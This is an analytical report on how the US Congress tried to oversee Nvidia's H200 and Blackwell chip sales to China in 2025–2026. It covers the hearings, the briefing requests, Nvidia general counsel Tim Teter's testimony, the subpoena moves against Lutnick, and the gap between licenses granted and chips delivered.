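Trump was undecided for several months in 2025 about allowing Blackwell chip sales to China. He talked about allowing a weakened version and discussing the chip with Xi Jinping. Moolenaar and Democratic senators objected. In November the administration decided against allowing a version to be sold there.

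This sequence is consistent with Congress having changed Trump's mind, but his own officials were also pressing him. Some of them had opposed Jensen Huang's request that Trump discuss AI chips with Xi. Even David Sacks, who defended sales of older chips, wanted to keep the best ones out of China.

Many of the same legislators opposed selling the H200 and Blackwell chips, for similar reasons and within a few weeks of each other, but Trump approved only the H200. The main difference seems to be that senior officials were willing to sell the H200 and opposed selling Blackwell. Congress may have strengthened the position of officials who wanted to refuse a sale, but its objections were not enough to prevent one that the administration favored.

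The January rule turned Trump's refusal into a licensing policy. The B30A, the version of Blackwell that Nvidia had planned for China, exceeds the rule's limit on total processing performance (TPP), so it remains under a presumption of denial even though its memory bandwidth is within the limit.

In April 2026 Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee, "We are not selling our best chips, namely Blackwell, at all," according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary*. Saying this publicly to senators makes a reversal more embarrassing, but it doesn't bind the president.

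### What hearings and briefing requests produced

Moolenaar asked Commerce for four briefings on the H20 and H200, with deadlines between August 2025 and February 2026. Officials may have given some of them in private. In public, Congress learned about the sales mostly by questioning officials at hearings. Those officials were more willing to say how few chips had shipped than how many they had licensed.

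On February 24, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked how many H200s the government had approved. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at Commerce, told her committee that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Lutnick gave senators the same answer on April 22 and said Chinese companies were struggling to get permission from their own government, according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*.

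Nvidia had said in March that it had licenses and orders for several Chinese customers. This and the Commerce Secretary's statement that Nvidia still hadn't sold any H200s could both be true, because a company needs a license and an order before it can ship anything. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) treats the two statements as conflicting.

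Senator Chris Coons, who had questioned Lutnick in April, wrote to him on May 5 to ask how many H200s Commerce had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had shipped by the end of April (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). He wanted an answer within a week. In July, Kessler told a House hearing only that "very few" had shipped, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

Congress got much more after the Megaspeed scandal broke in the autumn. On November 12, Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford, the House Intelligence chairman, sent a second request for Huang, Teter and Kessler to appear (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026)). They threatened to subpoena Huang and Teter unless the two agreed to interviews by the next evening, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

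Huang was questioned for about 11 hours on December 1, and Teter appeared the next day. Crawford had signed the request, but his committee was not part of Huang's interview (Barmann, 2026, *Nvidia Subpoenaed By DOJ As Part of China Investigation*). The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, met Huang separately, and Crawford's office protested.

Teter gave the committees their most important new information about the H200 licenses. In early 2026, Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for the sales. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu, and the companies sent back edits. He combined their positions and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

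Lutnick had given Congress a different account on February 10, saying that Commerce had worked out the terms with the State Department, BNN Bloomberg reported. He didn't mention that Chinese buyers had proposed changes, though he may not have known.

Commerce had some reason to consult the buyers, since there would be no sales if no customer accepted the conditions. But the conditions were supposed to restrain those same companies. According to Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, Teter said more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. Teter also knew of no checks Nvidia had made inside China on where the H200s had ended up.

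Accounts differ on which document the Chinese companies saw. Senator Andy Kim said Teter had been able to shape export control rules before Commerce issued them. Evans, who worked from the full transcript, describes a draft of license terms, which would be separate from the January rule. If Evans is right, the buyers may have influenced the customer checks in their licenses, but the testimony doesn't show that they influenced the rule's protections for American supply.

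Congress had more trouble getting Lutnick to testify about the scandal. He agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, then withdrew. Tim Scott, the chairman, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and told Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*). Scott also said he would summon Kessler. The senior Democrats on two tax committees had already asked Lutnick to preserve records on Nvidia's license applications and the chip tariff (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). These records may include the evidence on motive that is still missing.

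After more negotiations involving the White House, Lutnick agreed on December 2 to testify publicly on December 17. At Huang's hearing the next day, Republican Thom Tillis pushed for a subpoena, and members authorized one by voice vote with no audible opposition, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Scott can issue it without another vote, but only if Lutnick fails to appear. The Justice Department's subpoena to Nvidia, reported that week in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), is part of a separate smuggling investigation.

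A Republican-led committee was now prepared to compel Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, to testify, which went much further than anything Moolenaar had threatened in his letters. Senators expect to ask Lutnick mainly about reports that he delayed action against Megaspeed. The committee already had the power to compel testimony, but the scandal seems to have made senators willing to use it.

### How many chips reached China

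Licenses and deliveries grew at very different rates in 2026:

| Date | Licenses | H200s delivered to China |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | No figure given to Congress | None |
| April 22 | Nvidia had reported licenses for several customers | None |
| May | About 10 Chinese companies cleared | No official figure |
| July 14 | About $10 billion in approvals | "Very few" |
| Summer | Up to 100,000 chips per company | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
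| November | Nearly 580,000 chips | Minimal sales overall |

Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the companies Commerce had approved by July included a unit of ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. By November, Commerce had licensed about 29 times as many H200s as ByteDance and Tencent combined had received. Teter testified that Nvidia had shipped a relatively small number before shipments stopped.

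At the reported Chinese price of about $27,000 a chip, those 20,000 H200s would have brought Nvidia around $540 million. Sales of the chip in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, and in November the company told investors to expect no such revenue from China in the following quarter. The H20 had done little better. Teter said Nvidia shipped only a small volume under the 2025 arrangement.

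Congress can't take much credit for these low numbers. If licenses had been the main limit, Chinese companies would have used most of the ones they had. Beijing was also restricting imports, and lawyers at Covington (2026) warned in January that Chinese regulators might block many exports that Washington licensed. Lutnick blamed Beijing too, but he had an interest in doing so because the alternative explanation was that his department's terms were unworkable.

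American conditions caused some of the delay. The Standard reported in April that disagreements over terms in both countries had held up shipments. Tom's Hardware cited reports of a backlog at BIS, where Kessler was reportedly reviewing every application himself. If pressure from Congress made him more careful or the customer checks stricter, it may have slowed the first deliveries by some months. The dates when each buyer received its American license, accepted the terms and got Beijing's permission would show how much of the wait came from Washington.

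The US refusal to license Blackwell was enough to stop legal sales, so Beijing has never had to decide whether to let Chinese companies import the chip.
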